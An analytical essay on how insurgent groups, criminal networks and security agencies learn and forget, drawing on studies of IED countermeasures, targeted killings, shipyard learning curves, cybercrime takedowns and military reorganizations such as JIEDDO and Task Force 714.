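The model also assumes that a unit of capability costs both sides the same. Insurgents with a tenth of the army's resources would then win only one contest in 11 by the second period, far below 39 percent. Either the insurgents got much more capability for their money than the army did, or the model leaves out something important.

The United States spent about 4 billion dollars a year on research and development against improvised bombs, and from 2007 it set aside another 50 billion for bomb-resistant vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon's counter-bomb agency spent 2.3 billion dollars on a jammer to stop insurgents from setting off bombs by radio. The insurgents switched to a different kind of trigger that cost them about the same as the old one.

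Despite all this spending, the detonation rate did not fall. Using two statistical methods, Trebbi and colleagues found no significant change with one and a small increase with the other, equivalent to a rise from 37 percent in 2006 to 40 percent in 2014. The chance that a bomb exploding near coalition troops killed or wounded someone also stayed about the same. The estimated increase, equivalent to a rise from 30 to 32.5 percent, was not statistically significant. Trebbi, Weese and colleagues (2020) reported the same stability in the published version.

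### What a flat line can mean

Trebbi and colleagues think both sides improved at about the same speed, although the simplest interpretation is that neither learned anything. In the contest model, insurgents with capability A succeed against an army with capability D at a rate of A/(A + D). If A is 2 and D is 3, they succeed 40 percent of the time. If both capabilities double, the rate is still 40 percent, but if only the army's doubles, it falls to 2/8, or 25 percent. The detonation rate depends only on the ratio between the two capabilities, so it can't show whether both stayed the same or both grew quickly.

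To choose between these explanations, researchers need to know what would have happened without the new equipment. Trebbi and colleagues tried for more than two years to get the records of the countermeasures declassified, but failed. They rely instead on accounts from the field, which suggest that new equipment usually worked at first. Canadian troops, for example, considered one type of armored vehicle resistant to bombs until the Taliban adapted their bombs and destroyed some of the vehicles. The researchers admit that they infer the insurgents' learning indirectly, and that the American equipment might just have been very poor value.

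A comparison with Afghan forces supports their interpretation. The Afghan police and army units without coalition support mostly didn't update their equipment. In a revised version of the paper, Trebbi, Weese and colleagues (2018) report that these forces became more likely to suffer casualties when a bomb exploded, with the clearest increase among the police. About 75 percent of the explosions that hit unsupported Afghan army units caused casualties, compared with about 50 percent for units with coalition support. This is the pattern to expect if the insurgents were improving and only some of their targets kept up.

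The overall casualty rate also depends on which troops are hit. From 2010 onwards, Afghan troops gradually replaced coalition troops in the field. If 90 of every 100 explosions hit coalition troops, with a casualty rate of 30 percent, and 10 hit unsupported Afghan units, with a rate of 75 percent, the overall rate is 34.5 percent. If 20 hit coalition troops and 80 hit unsupported Afghan units, the overall rate rises to 66 percent, even if the insurgents have learned nothing. Trebbi and colleagues think this shift caused most of the increase in the overall casualty rate, so they compare each type of unit with itself over time.

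One estimate of what the American spending achieved uses the Afghan police as a comparison. If the casualty rate for coalition troops had risen as fast as it did for the police, insurgents would have carried out 849 more attacks that caused casualties. With a soldier's life valued at 10 million dollars and one casualty per attack, the benefit would be about 8.5 billion dollars, or roughly 10 percent of the estimated cost of 80 billion or more. With 1.5 casualties per attack, it would be about 15 percent.

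Trebbi and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are speculative. They value a wounded soldier as highly as a dead one, which makes the equipment look better than it was. But they leave out the benefits to troops in Iraq, whom some of the spending probably protected too. The police are also an imperfect stand-in for coalition troops, because they drove ordinary pickup trucks and took on more of the fighting as the coalition withdrew.

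The records are less useful for measuring response time. A new countermeasure should lower the detonation rate until the insurgents adapt, and the length of the dip would show how long they took. The casualty rate for coalition troops did dip briefly a few times, but without the dates of the countermeasures, nobody can say why. The trend over nine years could be flat whether the insurgents took three weeks to respond or six months. Trebbi and colleagues' evidence therefore shows that the insurgents kept up over the whole period, but not that they reacted faster than the army.

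The army did make progress in one district, Panjwai in Kandahar province, where the chance that a bomb would explode fell by about three percentage points a year because Afghan and coalition forces found more bombs first. The bombs that did explode were as dangerous as before. The troops in Panjwai had combined their new equipment with foot patrols, development aid and efforts to win over residents. Trebbi and colleagues suggest that this approach could be a model for other places, but Panjwai is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere because they singled out the district for its success.

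### Two wars, two results

The coalition did better against bombs in Iraq than in Afghanistan. In *How the IED Won*, Shell (2017), a US Navy bomb disposal officer who served in both countries, gives the number of bomb attacks that insurgents needed to cause one casualty. The number rose from five to 20 in Iraq, while in Afghanistan it fell from 14 to 11 by 2010.

Better armor and jammers helped in Iraq, where the insurgents faced much the same equipment. This suggests an agency can pull ahead of insurgents on one measure. But Shell argues that a change in the war itself was decisive. The number of attacks fell sharply from June 2007, when more Sunni tribesmen began to work with American forces.

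In Afghanistan, coalition bomb casualties jumped after 2010 because the new strategy sent more soldiers out on foot among the population. They fell once Afghan forces took the lead, but bomb attacks on those forces rose by 124 percent in 2012. The insurgents may have switched to easier targets rather than become better at attacking coalition troops, much as smugglers move to an unpatrolled coast.

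Shell also reports that troops in both wars improved at finding and clearing bombs, from 40 percent in the earliest months to 60 percent by the end of 2011. This seems to conflict with the flat detonation rate in *Insurgent Learning*, but the records in that paper begin in 2006, more than four years into the Afghan war. From 2006 to 2014, troops and police found about 61 percent of the bombs in those records, including the stores, so most of the improvement in Afghanistan may have come before 2006. The two sources may also count bombs differently, since *Insurgent Learning* includes those aimed at Afghan forces and civilians.

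Even the gains in Iraq did little to discourage the bombers. Shell compares a $265 bomb with the $525,000 armored vehicle it can disable. At $265 a bomb, insurgents spent about $1,300 per casualty when it took five bombs to cause one, and about $5,300 when it took 20. Over the two wars, bombs got cheaper while armor, jammers and mine detectors got more expensive.

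## Arrests, killings and takedowns as natural experiments

Arrests and killings show how much a group remembers more directly than counts of attacks do, because the group loses a particular person on a particular date. If its work gets worse afterwards, some of what it knew was probably in that person's head.

Researchers call an arrest, killing or takedown a natural experiment if it changes one group and leaves a similar group alone, without the researchers arranging it. The comparison is most reliable when chance decides which group loses someone, but this is rare because police and armies choose their targets.

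### How much shipyards forgot

Researchers who study companies describe organizational forgetting with a short formula:

Kₜ = λ × Kₜ₋₁ + qₜ

K is an organization's stock of knowledge, measured in units of past output, such as ships. The new experience it gains in month t is qₜ, and λ is the share of last month's stock that survives. If λ is 1, the organization forgets nothing, and K equals its total past output.

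Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated λ in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), using records from the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. One estimate was 0.75, which means that a yard lost a quarter of its knowledge every month. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have about 3 percent of its knowledge left after a year (0.75¹²).

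Forgetting also limits how much an organization can know, even if it never stops working. Its stock of knowledge levels off at q/(1 − λ), where q is output per period and λ is the share of knowledge kept from one period to the next. A shipyard that builds one ship a month and has a monthly λ of 0.75 never has more than four ships' worth of knowledge. If λ is 0.95, the limit is 20 ships' worth.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data from primary sources in the US National Archives and found much less forgetting, possibly none. The new data let him account for changes in what the yards built. Workers are slower on an unfamiliar ship, and a researcher who doesn't know about the change could mistake their slowness for forgetting.

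In *The Infinite Alphabet* (2025), the physicist César Hidalgo puts Thompson's rate of knowledge loss at 3 to 6 percent a month, compared with 15 to 25 percent for Argote and her co-authors. According to the blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, which quotes the passage, Hidalgo infers that a yard that stopped building would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is true only at the top of his range, since 48 percent of the knowledge would remain after a year at 6 percent a month, but 69 percent would remain at 3 percent. Thompson himself concluded, more cautiously, that the rate may be zero.

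Aircraft factories also seem to forget less than researchers once thought. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes a study by the economists Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski of two airliners, the MD-80 and the L-1011. When workers went on strike, supervisors and managers replaced them on the production line. Costs rose slightly around the time of each strike and soon returned to normal. Over longer periods, shortages of parts and similar disruptions accounted for much of what earlier researchers had blamed on forgetting.

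Arresting a boat crew is a little like a strike, because the organizers are still there and can teach the next crew. But a smuggling crew may spend years in prison, while strikers come back after a few weeks. The aircraft study has no counterpart to arresting the organizers. The shipyards and aircraft factories also had drawings, payrolls and training programs, so they probably forgot more slowly than a group that keeps everything in its members' heads.

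### Leaving and getting rusty

An organization can forget because people leave or because those who stay lose their skills. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) separated the two by studying ambulance companies in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. This was possible because the records linked each emergency to the paramedics who handled it, while earlier researchers had figures only for whole firms.

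In their version of the formula, employees who stay keep a share λ of their past experience from one period to the next. The firm keeps a share γ of the experience of people who have left, for instance through colleagues they trained or procedures they improved. μ is the value of a newcomer's recent experience compared with an established colleague's.

If newcomers learn as much from each emergency as veterans do, μ is 1, and departures account for (λ − γ)/(1 − γ) of the forgetting. For example, if λ is 0.9 and γ is 0.7, departures account for 0.2/0.3, or two thirds, and skill decay accounts for the rest. David and Brachet likewise found that turnover had twice the effect of skill decay.

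In a smuggling ring that writes nothing down and whose members don't know one another's jobs, γ may be close to zero. With the same λ of 0.9, departures would account for 90 percent of the forgetting. David and Brachet argue that poor records make both problems worse, because veterans have nothing to refresh their memories and newcomers have nothing to study.

A trafficking ring can save its best captain for the most difficult run, while an ambulance company has to send whichever crew is nearest. But an arrested smuggler may start working against the ring, as Max Mermelstein did, which isn't usually a risk when a paramedic resigns.

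Skills lost through lack of practice can come back. Fitzgerald, Gupta and Schwab (2026), in *Physician Learning and Forgetting*, studied US military doctors returning from deployment. In a surgeon's first two months back, patients had to return to the hospital 48 percent more often, but the rate was back to normal within six months. Obstetricians performed more cesarean sections than usual for up to nine months.

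A bomb-maker who leaves prison may recover his skills as a surgeon does, if he can find somewhere to practice. But he has no colleagues nearby, the police may be watching him, and the army may have changed its jammers while he was in prison.

### Ten skilled posts

The damage from an arrest depends on how long a replacement takes to learn the job. A ring with ten skilled posts might lose one experienced member every month and fill each post immediately. If replacements need six months to become competent, six of the ten members are novices at any time, compared with two if replacements need only two months.

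If experienced members fail on 10 percent of their jobs and novices on 40 percent, the ring with the longer training time fails on (6 × 40 + 4 × 10)/10, or 28 percent, of its jobs. The other ring fails on 16 percent, even though the police arrest members of both rings at the same rate. If training took ten months, a ring would have no experienced members left.

Random arrests do less damage because the police catch some novices. Each member then has a 90 percent chance of lasting another month. If training takes six months, the group has an average of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵, or about 4.7, novices. If training takes two months, it has 1.9. Choosing whom to arrest therefore matters much more against a group whose jobs are hard to learn.

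In real groups, some posts matter more than others. *The Game is the Game* (Catlin, Berlusconi and Lloyd, 2025) analyzes a two-year Italian investigation of a ring that smuggled cocaine and hashish, during which the police arrested a key member. Even in this fairly flat and short-lived group, a few people organized most of the business and kept it going under pressure. The police could therefore do the group great harm with a few arrests if they knew who these people were.

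A ring can protect its specialists by keeping them out of sight, but they then have fewer people to teach. Manzi and Calderoni simulated a Naples drug organization in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* and found that groups that put secrecy first survived heavy arrests better than groups that put efficiency first, but did worse when arrests were lighter.

### Killing bomb-makers and commanders

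Israel's killings of Palestinian militants after 2000 are the best-known attempt to deprive a group of its skilled members. The political scientist Daniel Byman argues in *Do Targeted Killings Work?* (2006) that bomb-makers, trainers, forgers and recruiters are scarce and need months or years to become good at their work. Hamas killed 185 Israelis in 34 attacks in 2002, or 5.4 per attack. In 2005 it killed 21 people in 179 attacks, or about one for every nine attacks.

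This looks like a group that had lost its experts but still had plenty of volunteers. But Israel also arrested large numbers of militants, sent its army back into the cities of the West Bank and built a barrier that kept bombers out. Hamas also launched many more rockets from Gaza, and these seldom killed anyone. If a group carried out 30 suicide bombings that killed six people each, then added 150 rocket attacks that killed one person for every ten attacks, its deaths per attack would fall from 6 to about 1.1 with no loss of skill.

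The barrier and the arrests could explain why the total number of deaths fell, but rockets can't. Byman acknowledges that the killings were only one of several measures. His figures are consistent with a loss of skill, but they don't show how much of the fall that loss caused.

Alex Wilner looked at a much shorter period in *Targeted Killings in Afghanistan* (2010). He compared Taliban attacks in the weeks before and after coalition forces killed each of four Taliban leaders. The attacks were less successful and less professional after the killings. Because the interval is short, something else, such as a new coalition strategy, is less likely to have caused the change. But four killings are very few, and a few weeks are too short to show how long the successors took to become competent, which mattered most in the example of the imaginary ring.

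The timing of strikes can also mislead, because armies often go after a commander when he has just had an unusually good run. Suppose his men carry out ten successful attacks in an average month, but by chance sometimes six and sometimes 14. If the army tends to find him after a month with 14, the following month will probably be quieter even if the missile misses.

Some researchers compare killings with failed attempts. Both kinds of target were important enough to attack, and luck helps decide who survives. Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) makes this comparison using 118 attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders. Campaigns were more likely to end, and violence more likely to fall, after successful attempts. But careful groups are harder to hit, so luck isn't the only difference. A war can also end because the leader's death demoralized his followers or set off a fight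 over the succession, even if the group still knew how to make bombs.

*Leadership Matters* (2017), by Max Abrahms and Jochen Mierau, compares militant groups whose leaders were killed in strikes with groups whose leaders escaped, in Afghanistan and Pakistan and in the West Bank and Gaza. Groups that lost a leader afterward directed a larger share of their violence at civilians. In *Explaining Terrorism* (2015), Abrahms and Philip Potter found that groups with weak leadership were also more likely to attack civilians.

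Abrahms and his co-authors think experienced leaders restrain their followers because they understand that killing civilians usually harms the cause. They think a group that loses such leaders loses judgment, because younger successors may not have learned this yet or may want to make a name for themselves.

A group that shifts its attacks from army bases to markets may have lost skill, since markets are easier to attack, but the pattern of attacks would look the same if it had switched for another reason. Death counts can also hide a loss of skill, because a less capable group may kill more people by switching to easier targets.

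### Why bureaucracies survive

Jenna Jordan doubts that removing leaders usually works. In *When Heads Roll* (2009), she examined 298 cases from 1945 to 2004 in which governments killed or captured leaders of militant groups. Large and old groups were especially likely to survive. In *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (2014), she attributes their survival to bureaucracy and popular support. A group with a clear division of labor, rules and people trained to step in can replace a leader without losing what he knew. A group with local support can find recruits, money and places to hide.

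Austin Long reached a similar conclusion in *Whack-a-Mole or Coup de Grace?* (2014), which compares militant organizations in Iraq and Afghanistan. Groups with established, specialized departments and routines that didn't depend on particular people withstood the loss of commanders much better than groups that relied on personal ties.

Both findings count against the claim that flat networks learn better, at least when it comes to retaining knowledge. Formal roles and standard procedures, which supporters of networks regard as slow and clumsy, preserve knowledge when a group loses members. The Islamic State fits this pattern, since it kept to its written plan after losing its two top leaders in April 2010.

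But a group can survive without keeping what its lost members knew, since one with rich backers may replace its dead with clumsy recruits and carry on for years. It is also hard to tell whether bureaucracy helps groups survive, because only groups that are already good at surviving have time to build one. The clearest counterexample is the Cali cocaine organization, which the Colombian police broke up despite its manuals and specialist staff.

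In *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), Bryan Price studied 207 groups from 1970 to 2008 and was more optimistic than Jordan about removing leaders. Groups that lost a leader in their first year were more than eight times as likely to end as groups that had not lost one. The effect was half as large by the time a group was about ten years old and had disappeared by about 20. The two disagree partly because they measured success differently. Jordan asked whether a group went quiet for the two years after losing a leader, while Price counted a group's end whenever it came. They agree that older groups are harder to destroy by removing leaders, as one would expect if a group's knowledge gradually spreads beyond its founders.

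### What happened to 821 criminal networks

Criminal groups in Europe show a similar pattern. In *Decoding the EU's most threatening criminal networks* (2026), Europol, the European Union's police agency, followed up the 821 networks that governments had listed as most threatening in 2024. By the end of 2025 only 198 of them, or 24 percent, were still on the list. The networks that remained tended to be larger, and they were more often hierarchical, decades old and involved in bribing officials. Almost half of them worked in several kinds of crime, compared with fewer than one in ten of those that dropped out. The networks that dropped out were more often loose or organized around a small core.

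Across the whole list, the share of hierarchical networks rose from 57 to 64 percent in two years. Criminals may have been learning to organize themselves better, but selection would also raise the share, because the police had removed more of the loose groups. Selection doesn't explain the whole rise, since the 533 newly listed networks were also more often hierarchical than the ones that dropped out.

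A network can leave the list without being destroyed. It may have split up, changed its name or gone quiet after a trial, when the police stop watching. Some countries also changed their criteria for listing networks. Europol suggests that some networks declined because the people who replaced an arrested or dead leader were less capable. Those networks would have forgotten some of what they knew, but Europol gives no figure for how often this happened.

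The comparison also does not isolate the effect of structure. Many of the hierarchical networks are mafia-style or family groups, whose members have known one another all their lives and seldom talk to the police. Their survival may have more to do with loyalty and bribery than with a chain of command. Still, among these networks at least, a loose structure did not protect the groups that had one.

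### Back online in a day

Police can measure recovery time much more precisely when the target is a website. Attack-for-hire sites, also called booters, let customers pay to knock another website offline by flooding it with traffic. The United States and its partners seized 48 of these sites' web addresses in December 2022 and another 13 in May 2023.

Anh Vu and colleagues measured the effects of the seizures in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), using visits to the sites, millions of attack records and conversations among users. Over half of the sites in the first wave came back, in a median of one day, and all of the sites in the second wave came back, in a median of two days.

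The sites that returned used new addresses that closely resembled the old ones, but they lost 80 to 90 percent of their visitors. The first wave of takedowns cut the number of attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 percent, and the second had little effect. Attacks returned to their earlier level within about six weeks. Some operators gave up, and users talked more about the risk of getting caught.

The site, its customers and the market therefore recovered at very different speeds. A site that is back in a day with 15 percent of its visitors has not really recovered, but the market can return to normal in six weeks because customers go to competitors that the police left alone.

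All of this could have happened without anyone learning much. When police seize a web address, the operator keeps his software, his attack servers and everything he knows, so he only has to register a new name. All the sites came back after the second wave, but this doesn't show that their operators had learned to recover from the first. Ten of the 13 addresses in the second wave belonged to successors of sites that the police had seized in the first. These operators had already shown that they would come back, while the less determined ones had dropped out.

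### Customers who move

Online drug markets recover similarly. In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2020), Abeer ElBahrawy and colleagues followed Bitcoin payments on 31 markets through 24 sudden closures, some caused by police raids and others by owners who stole the money. Each time, many users quickly moved to another market, usually the largest one still open, so overall trade soon recovered even though the closed market usually stayed closed. Judged by total sales alone, the trade would look resilient even if the people who had run the closed market were in prison.

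Users of online drug markets sometimes learn from police operations. In the summer of 2017 the Dutch police secretly ran a drug market called Hansa for about a month. During that time the authorities closed its larger rival, AlphaBay, and many of AlphaBay's users moved to Hansa. In *Lost in the Dream?* (2018), Rolf van Wegberg and Thijmen Verburgh studied sellers who later moved to a third market. Those who came from Hansa were more likely than the others to start again with new names or encryption keys. They had learned to be careful, but they lost the good reviews they had collected under their old names.

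After police disrupted two encrypted phone services, customers moved to a third, ANOM, without knowing that the FBI was running it and reading every message. Police had broken into EncroChat in 2020 and shut down Sky ECC in March 2021. Within about three months of the Sky ECC shutdown, the number of ANOM users rose from roughly 3,000 to 9,000, according to the US Justice Department.

The criminals did very well on response time, replacing a compromised service in weeks. They had learned that Sky ECC was unsafe, but not how to tell whether a phone company was honest. The trade has since scattered among smaller services. Police took down two of these, Ghost and Matrix, in 2024.

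### Ransomware crews

Ransomware crews break into computers, lock the files and demand payment for the key. The largest of them, LockBit, rented its software to other criminals, known as affiliates. In February 2024 the British National Crime Agency and its partners seized LockBit's servers. The group had a new site within about a week, but the agency later reported that active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69 and that average monthly LockBit attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 percent.

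The crew still had its programmers and had not forgotten how to write good software, but it had lost its partners' trust. Affiliates had good reason to work with someone else after the police took over the crew's website, mocked its leader, published the affiliates' user names and found data that victims had paid to have deleted.

Help Net Security's *Global law enforcement actions put pressure on cybercrime networks* (2025) reports that when a large ransomware group breaks up, its members often form smaller ones and carry on. Colombia's traffickers did the same in the 1990s. The know-how stays in the trade after the group that built it is gone.

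Police from several countries seized the servers of Emotet, a program that spread other criminals' malware, in January 2021, and its operators took about ten months to return. The sellers of Lumma Stealer, which steals passwords, recovered much faster. Microsoft and its partners took down about 2,300 of its web addresses in May 2025, and by July the number of targets was back near its usual level, according to the security company Trend Micro.

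These recovery times depend on how much the police took. Emotet's operators lost servers and a large network of infected computers, which they had to rebuild, while Lumma's developers lost mostly web addresses. In November 2025 the police took more than a thousand servers from the sellers of Rhadamanthys, a password stealer like Lumma, and arrested a suspect, according to Help Net Security. The people who set up the servers can replace even a thousand of them if they are free and still have the code.

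### Does written code help a group remember?

When a bomb-maker is arrested, the group loses his skill, but it can still use an arrested programmer's code. In David and Brachet's formula, written code raises γ, the share of a departed member's knowledge that the group keeps. Even a careless group can store a copy in another country. A new recruit can also run the program on his first day, which shortens the training time that did so much damage in the imaginary ring.

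Code can remain in use after the group that wrote it is gone. In 2021 someone published the source code of the Babuk ransomware. Two years later the security company SentinelOne had found about ten other ransomware families that had used it to attack one kind of server. LockBit's tool for building ransomware leaked in 2022, and criminals unconnected to the group began using it. By then, arresting everyone in the original crews would not have taken the programs out of circulation.

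But adapting code to new defenses takes people who understand it. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* retells an example of Hidalgo's from the early American textile industry. Moses Brown had bought a spinning machine that two Scotsmen had copied from an English design, but he couldn't get it to work until Samuel Slater, who had worked with such machines in England, came and repaired it. A crew that inherits a program without its author has the same problem once antivirus companies learn to recognize the program. Language models that can read and rewrite software have made the author easier to replace.

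The files a group keeps can also become evidence against it, as the Cali traffickers found. In 2022 someone angry at the Russian ransomware crew Conti published its internal chats, source code and training material. Security researchers could then see how the crew hired people, what it taught them and whom it planned to attack. The LockBit raid gave police more than 7,000 decryption keys, which they could offer to victims. Thorough records help a crew preserve its methods after an arrest, but they also reveal more to its pursuers if they are leaked or seized.

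No one has measured how much of a crew's skill survives the loss of its programmers, because police can rarely reach them. Many, including Lumma's main developer, live in Russia. Most recovery times so far come from groups that lost equipment but kept their people. Researchers could compare how often a crew updated its software before and after a programmer's arrest, as they did with Taliban attacks before and after a commander's death.

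## Reviews of how agencies learn

Armies and police agencies leave much better records of their learning than the groups they pursue do, because auditors, inspectors and military colleges examine their work afterward. Auditors tend to look for faults, while officers who write about their own units tend to find successes, so it helps to read both.

### Six years against a few days

The American response to roadside bombs in Iraq is the best-documented case. Smith, an Australian brigadier who had dealt with these bombs on several tours, dates each step in *Improvised Explosive Devices in Iraq, 2003-09* (2011), counting from October 2003. By about then, bombs were killing twice as many American soldiers each month as guns, rockets and mortars.

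That same month General John Abizaid, who commanded American forces in the region, asked Washington for a "Manhattan-like project" against the bombs. The Army set up a task force of 12 people. The Pentagon enlarged and renamed it several times, and in early 2006 it became the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization, or JIEDDO, under a retired four-star general. That was about two and a half years after the first bomb death of the occupation.

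Other parts of the response moved at different speeds. Troops improvised armor for their vehicles almost at once, and units leaving for Iraq were training with lessons from there by early 2004. But in June 2005 commanders asked for 1,169 trucks that could withstand mines, and the Pentagon did not start a program to buy them until November 2006. More than 20 years earlier, South African engineers had perfected the V-shaped hull that such trucks need.

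Smith concludes that the full response took at least six years. The figure is approximate because his study ends in 2009, when the Pentagon was moving the work into its ordinary budget. He also thinks the bombs in Afghanistan showed that the response was still incomplete.

Insurgents seemed to be much faster. In Government Executive's *Adapt Or Die* (2007), Army officers said that insurgent cells needed only days to adjust to a new American technique, so soldiers changed tactics almost weekly. Captain Ike Sallee, who commanded a company in Baghdad, found the Army's central intelligence system largely useless because reports went up for analysis and came back too late. He built his own network of informants and gave them cell phones.

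Comparing days with six years exaggerates the insurgents' lead, because the two figures measure different things. A cell could change where it hid its bombs in days, while the Pentagon needed years to set up an organization, retrain an army and find factories to build trucks. An American platoon that changed tactics every week was only a little slower than the cell it was chasing. The comparable insurgent figure would be the time a new bomb design took to reach most of Iraq's insurgent groups, which nobody has measured. Officers may also have remembered mainly the cells that adapted, because the others soon stopped being a threat.

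The insurgents' lead mattered most when the Pentagon relied on advanced technology. Carr, a US Marine engineer who had worked against IEDs in Iraq, argues in his thesis, *Defeating the IED* (2011), that insurgents could alter a bomb faster than anyone could develop a high-tech countermeasure. He thinks the programs that worked best were simple ones, such as thicker armor and mine rollers.

### A smaller army that was slower

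Smith found that Australia responded to the bombs more slowly than the United States despite having a smaller military, which suggests that size alone does not explain why large organizations are slow. Australia had troops in the same war and access to the same information, but it took its first institutional step 15 months after the Americans and created its own task force 28 months after theirs. Its army did not begin regular courses on the bombs until July 2008, about five years after they appeared.

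Australia never had more than 800 troops on the ground in Iraq, and none of them died in combat. Smith notes that the Pentagon expanded its counter-bomb effort after jumps in deaths, and he suspects that casualties focus leaders' attention. Losses threaten a smuggling ring's survival, so urgency may explain some of the speed that people attribute to flat networks.

Australia was also lucky. It had ordered a mine-resistant truck in the 1990s to defend its own territory, so its troops had the right vehicle in Iraq two years before most American troops did.

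### Eighteen billion dollars and no measure of success

Congress gave JIEDDO more than $18 billion through fiscal year 2011. Its mission was to defeat improvised bombs "as weapons of strategic influence". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that nobody had turned this mission into goals with measurable results.

According to GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2012), JIEDDO mostly counted its own activity, such as the share of its projects that it had assessed. It tried and abandoned three systems for listing all the military's counter-bomb projects. In 2011 its staff had to check 887 accounting codes one by one to identify its 223 active projects. Different parts of the military spent about $104 million on six systems that disable bombs with beams of energy, without the services working together on them.

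An organization that can't measure results has trouble learning from its experiments, however many it runs. Carr recalls a project to train bees to find bombs, and a man who believed that transcendental meditation could stop the enemy from wanting to make bombs. In March's terms, JIEDDO explored widely but had a poor basis for choosing which methods to exploit.

Carr thinks JIEDDO's mission was impossible, like ordering an office in Washington to stop insurgents from using Kalashnikov rifles. He thinks bomb use in Iraq declined because the insurgency did. If he is right, some of the blame belongs to the people who wrote the mission. But JIEDDO could have kept a list of its projects whatever its mission was. In January 2012, six years after its creation, it issued a plan whose 230 measures of progress covered only its own projects.

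### Rules or bad management?

People often blame an agency's slowness on its rules, but only some of the delays in these reviews came from rules.

**Procurement.** The Pentagon's buying process dates from the Cold War and is notoriously slow. Buying mine-resistant trucks quickly required a waiver to use foreign steel, and four American steel mills had to double their capacity. But the program sped up under the same laws after the new defense secretary, Robert Gates, made the trucks the Pentagon's top priority in May 2007. Trucks went to the war zone by air. Most of the 17 months between the commanders' request and the start of the program therefore looks like a failure of leadership. The Pentagon had a reason for caution, because money spent on trucks could not go to weapons it might need in a larger war. Gates cut back the F-22 fighter to pay for his priorities.

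**Legal limits** are the clearest case of delay caused by rules. The Coast Guard had to send semi-submersible crews home until Congress changed the law, which no manager could have fixed. In Iraq, military officers led teams that included CIA and FBI staff but had little authority to give those staff orders. Lamb and Munsing (2011), in *Secret Weapon*, a study of these teams for the National Defense University, report that agencies could cripple a team by withholding support.

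**Evidence rules.** By 2007 American troops in Iraq were increasingly getting warrants from Iraqi courts and collecting evidence for trials. This slowed each case, but convictions kept insurgents, and what they knew, off the streets for longer. Lamb and Munsing explain that insurgents held without a conviction had just enough time to rest and learn the latest techniques from other prisoners before their release. The extra legal work also pushed the teams to adapt police software for mapping insurgent networks.

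**Staff rotation.** Ordinary American units spent a year in Iraq before another unit replaced them. The Modern War Institute's *Rapid and Radical Adaptation in Counterinsurgency*, by the retired colonel Liam Collins, argues that these units were unlikely to begin changes that would take longer than a year. Members of a special operations task force served shorter tours but had a reason to start longer projects because they knew they would be back within months. Since one part of the same military handled rotation differently, the delay came from management rather than law. But some observers told Lamb and Munsing that people did their best work on their third or fourth tour and then grew complacent, which fits March's finding that a moderate amount of turnover helps.

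Targets that count arrests and seizures can mislead an agency about whether its methods are improving. Suppose traffickers ship 100 tons of a drug and the police seize 10, and the next year they ship 200 tons and the police seize 18. Seizures have risen by 80 percent, but the share seized has fallen from 10 to 9 percent. An agency that judges itself by tonnage will conclude that its methods are improving and keep them. This is poor management, but measuring the share seized is difficult because nobody knows exactly how much the traffickers shipped.

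### From ten raids a month to ten a night

Task Force 714, the special operations force hunting al-Qaeda in Iraq, shows how much a hierarchy can change. General Stanley McChrystal took command of it in October 2003. According to the Modern War Institute, it carried out ten operations against Abu Musab al-Zarqawi's network in April 2004. Shultz (2018), in *The Irreducible Minimum*, counts 18 raids across all of Iraq in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006. The starting figures measure different things, but both accounts put the peak at around 300 a month, or ten a night.

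At first the task force carried out raids very well but was bad at learning from them. Captured computers and phones piled up in storage rooms, and raiding teams sometimes waited days for a new lead. McChrystal made studying the captured material the main effort. Raiders drew sketches of where they had found each prisoner and document, which helped the interrogators, and analysts in Washington could comment on captured files within hours. Staff from several intelligence agencies worked under one roof. Everyone shared what they knew in a daily video briefing, which by 2007 linked up to 72 sites, and local commanders could then act without asking permission. Raids began to lead to new raids within hours instead of days or weeks.

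Better sharing doesn't fully explain the task force's results, because the task force also grew. It started with one Predator drone and one helicopter with a camera, and ended with dozens of surveillance aircraft. Its interrogation staff rose from about a dozen to more than 100. Lamb and Munsing say that such teams cost next to nothing compared with new weapons, but they leave out the cost of the aircraft that the teams depended on.

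The reorganization wasn't especially quick either. Nearly three years passed between McChrystal's arrival and the month with 300 raids, slightly longer than it took to create JIEDDO. The change also depended on hierarchy. McChrystal could order his own people to share information, and his chief of staff made clear that anyone who resisted would soon lose their job. The German anarchists who couldn't agree on how to smuggle their newspaper had nobody with that power.

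The number of raids shows that the task force was working faster, but not that it was defeating its enemy. Lamb and Munsing report that its raids were already impressive by the end of 2004, yet the cells it hit kept re-forming. Shultz reports more than 1,400 violent incidents a week in Iraq in September 2006, just after the raids reached 300 a month, nearly 1,800 a week in the summer of 2007, and under 200 by the end of 2009. Violence therefore kept rising for about a year after the raids reached their peak rate, and fell after the American troop surge and the alliance with Sunni tribes.

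McChrystal told Shultz that his commanders could see al-Qaeda in Iraq weakening by the end of 2006, before the violence fell. This is plausible, since a group may lose skilled people before its attacks decline. Admiral William McRaven, McChrystal's deputy and successor, said they could see how long a bomb-making unit took to recover after a raid. Those recovery times would be some of the best available evidence of how fast insurgents learn, but Shultz gives no figures, and his account relies heavily on the people who ran the task force. In Afghanistan, a study in Small Wars Journal tentatively concluded that a large increase in night raids after 2009 had done little to weaken the insurgents' organization.

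The task force's methods were also fragile. Lamb and Munsing found that the teams' performance rose and fell, and that by 2011 the military had not written what the teams had learned into its doctrine. Intelligence analysts who began saying "we" about their team risked losing access to secrets, because their home agencies thought their loyalty had shifted to the team. Much of what the teams knew stayed with people who kept returning to Iraq, similar to how a smuggling ring's knowledge stays with its members.

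### Why agencies can afford to learn slowly

Agencies survive mistakes that would destroy a cell. If an army has a 10 percent chance of catching a cell each month, the cell has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of lasting the six years that Smith gives for the Pentagon's response (0.9⁷²). New cells replace it, but they know only what they have picked up from others. After those six years, the Pentagon still had its records, schools and staff.

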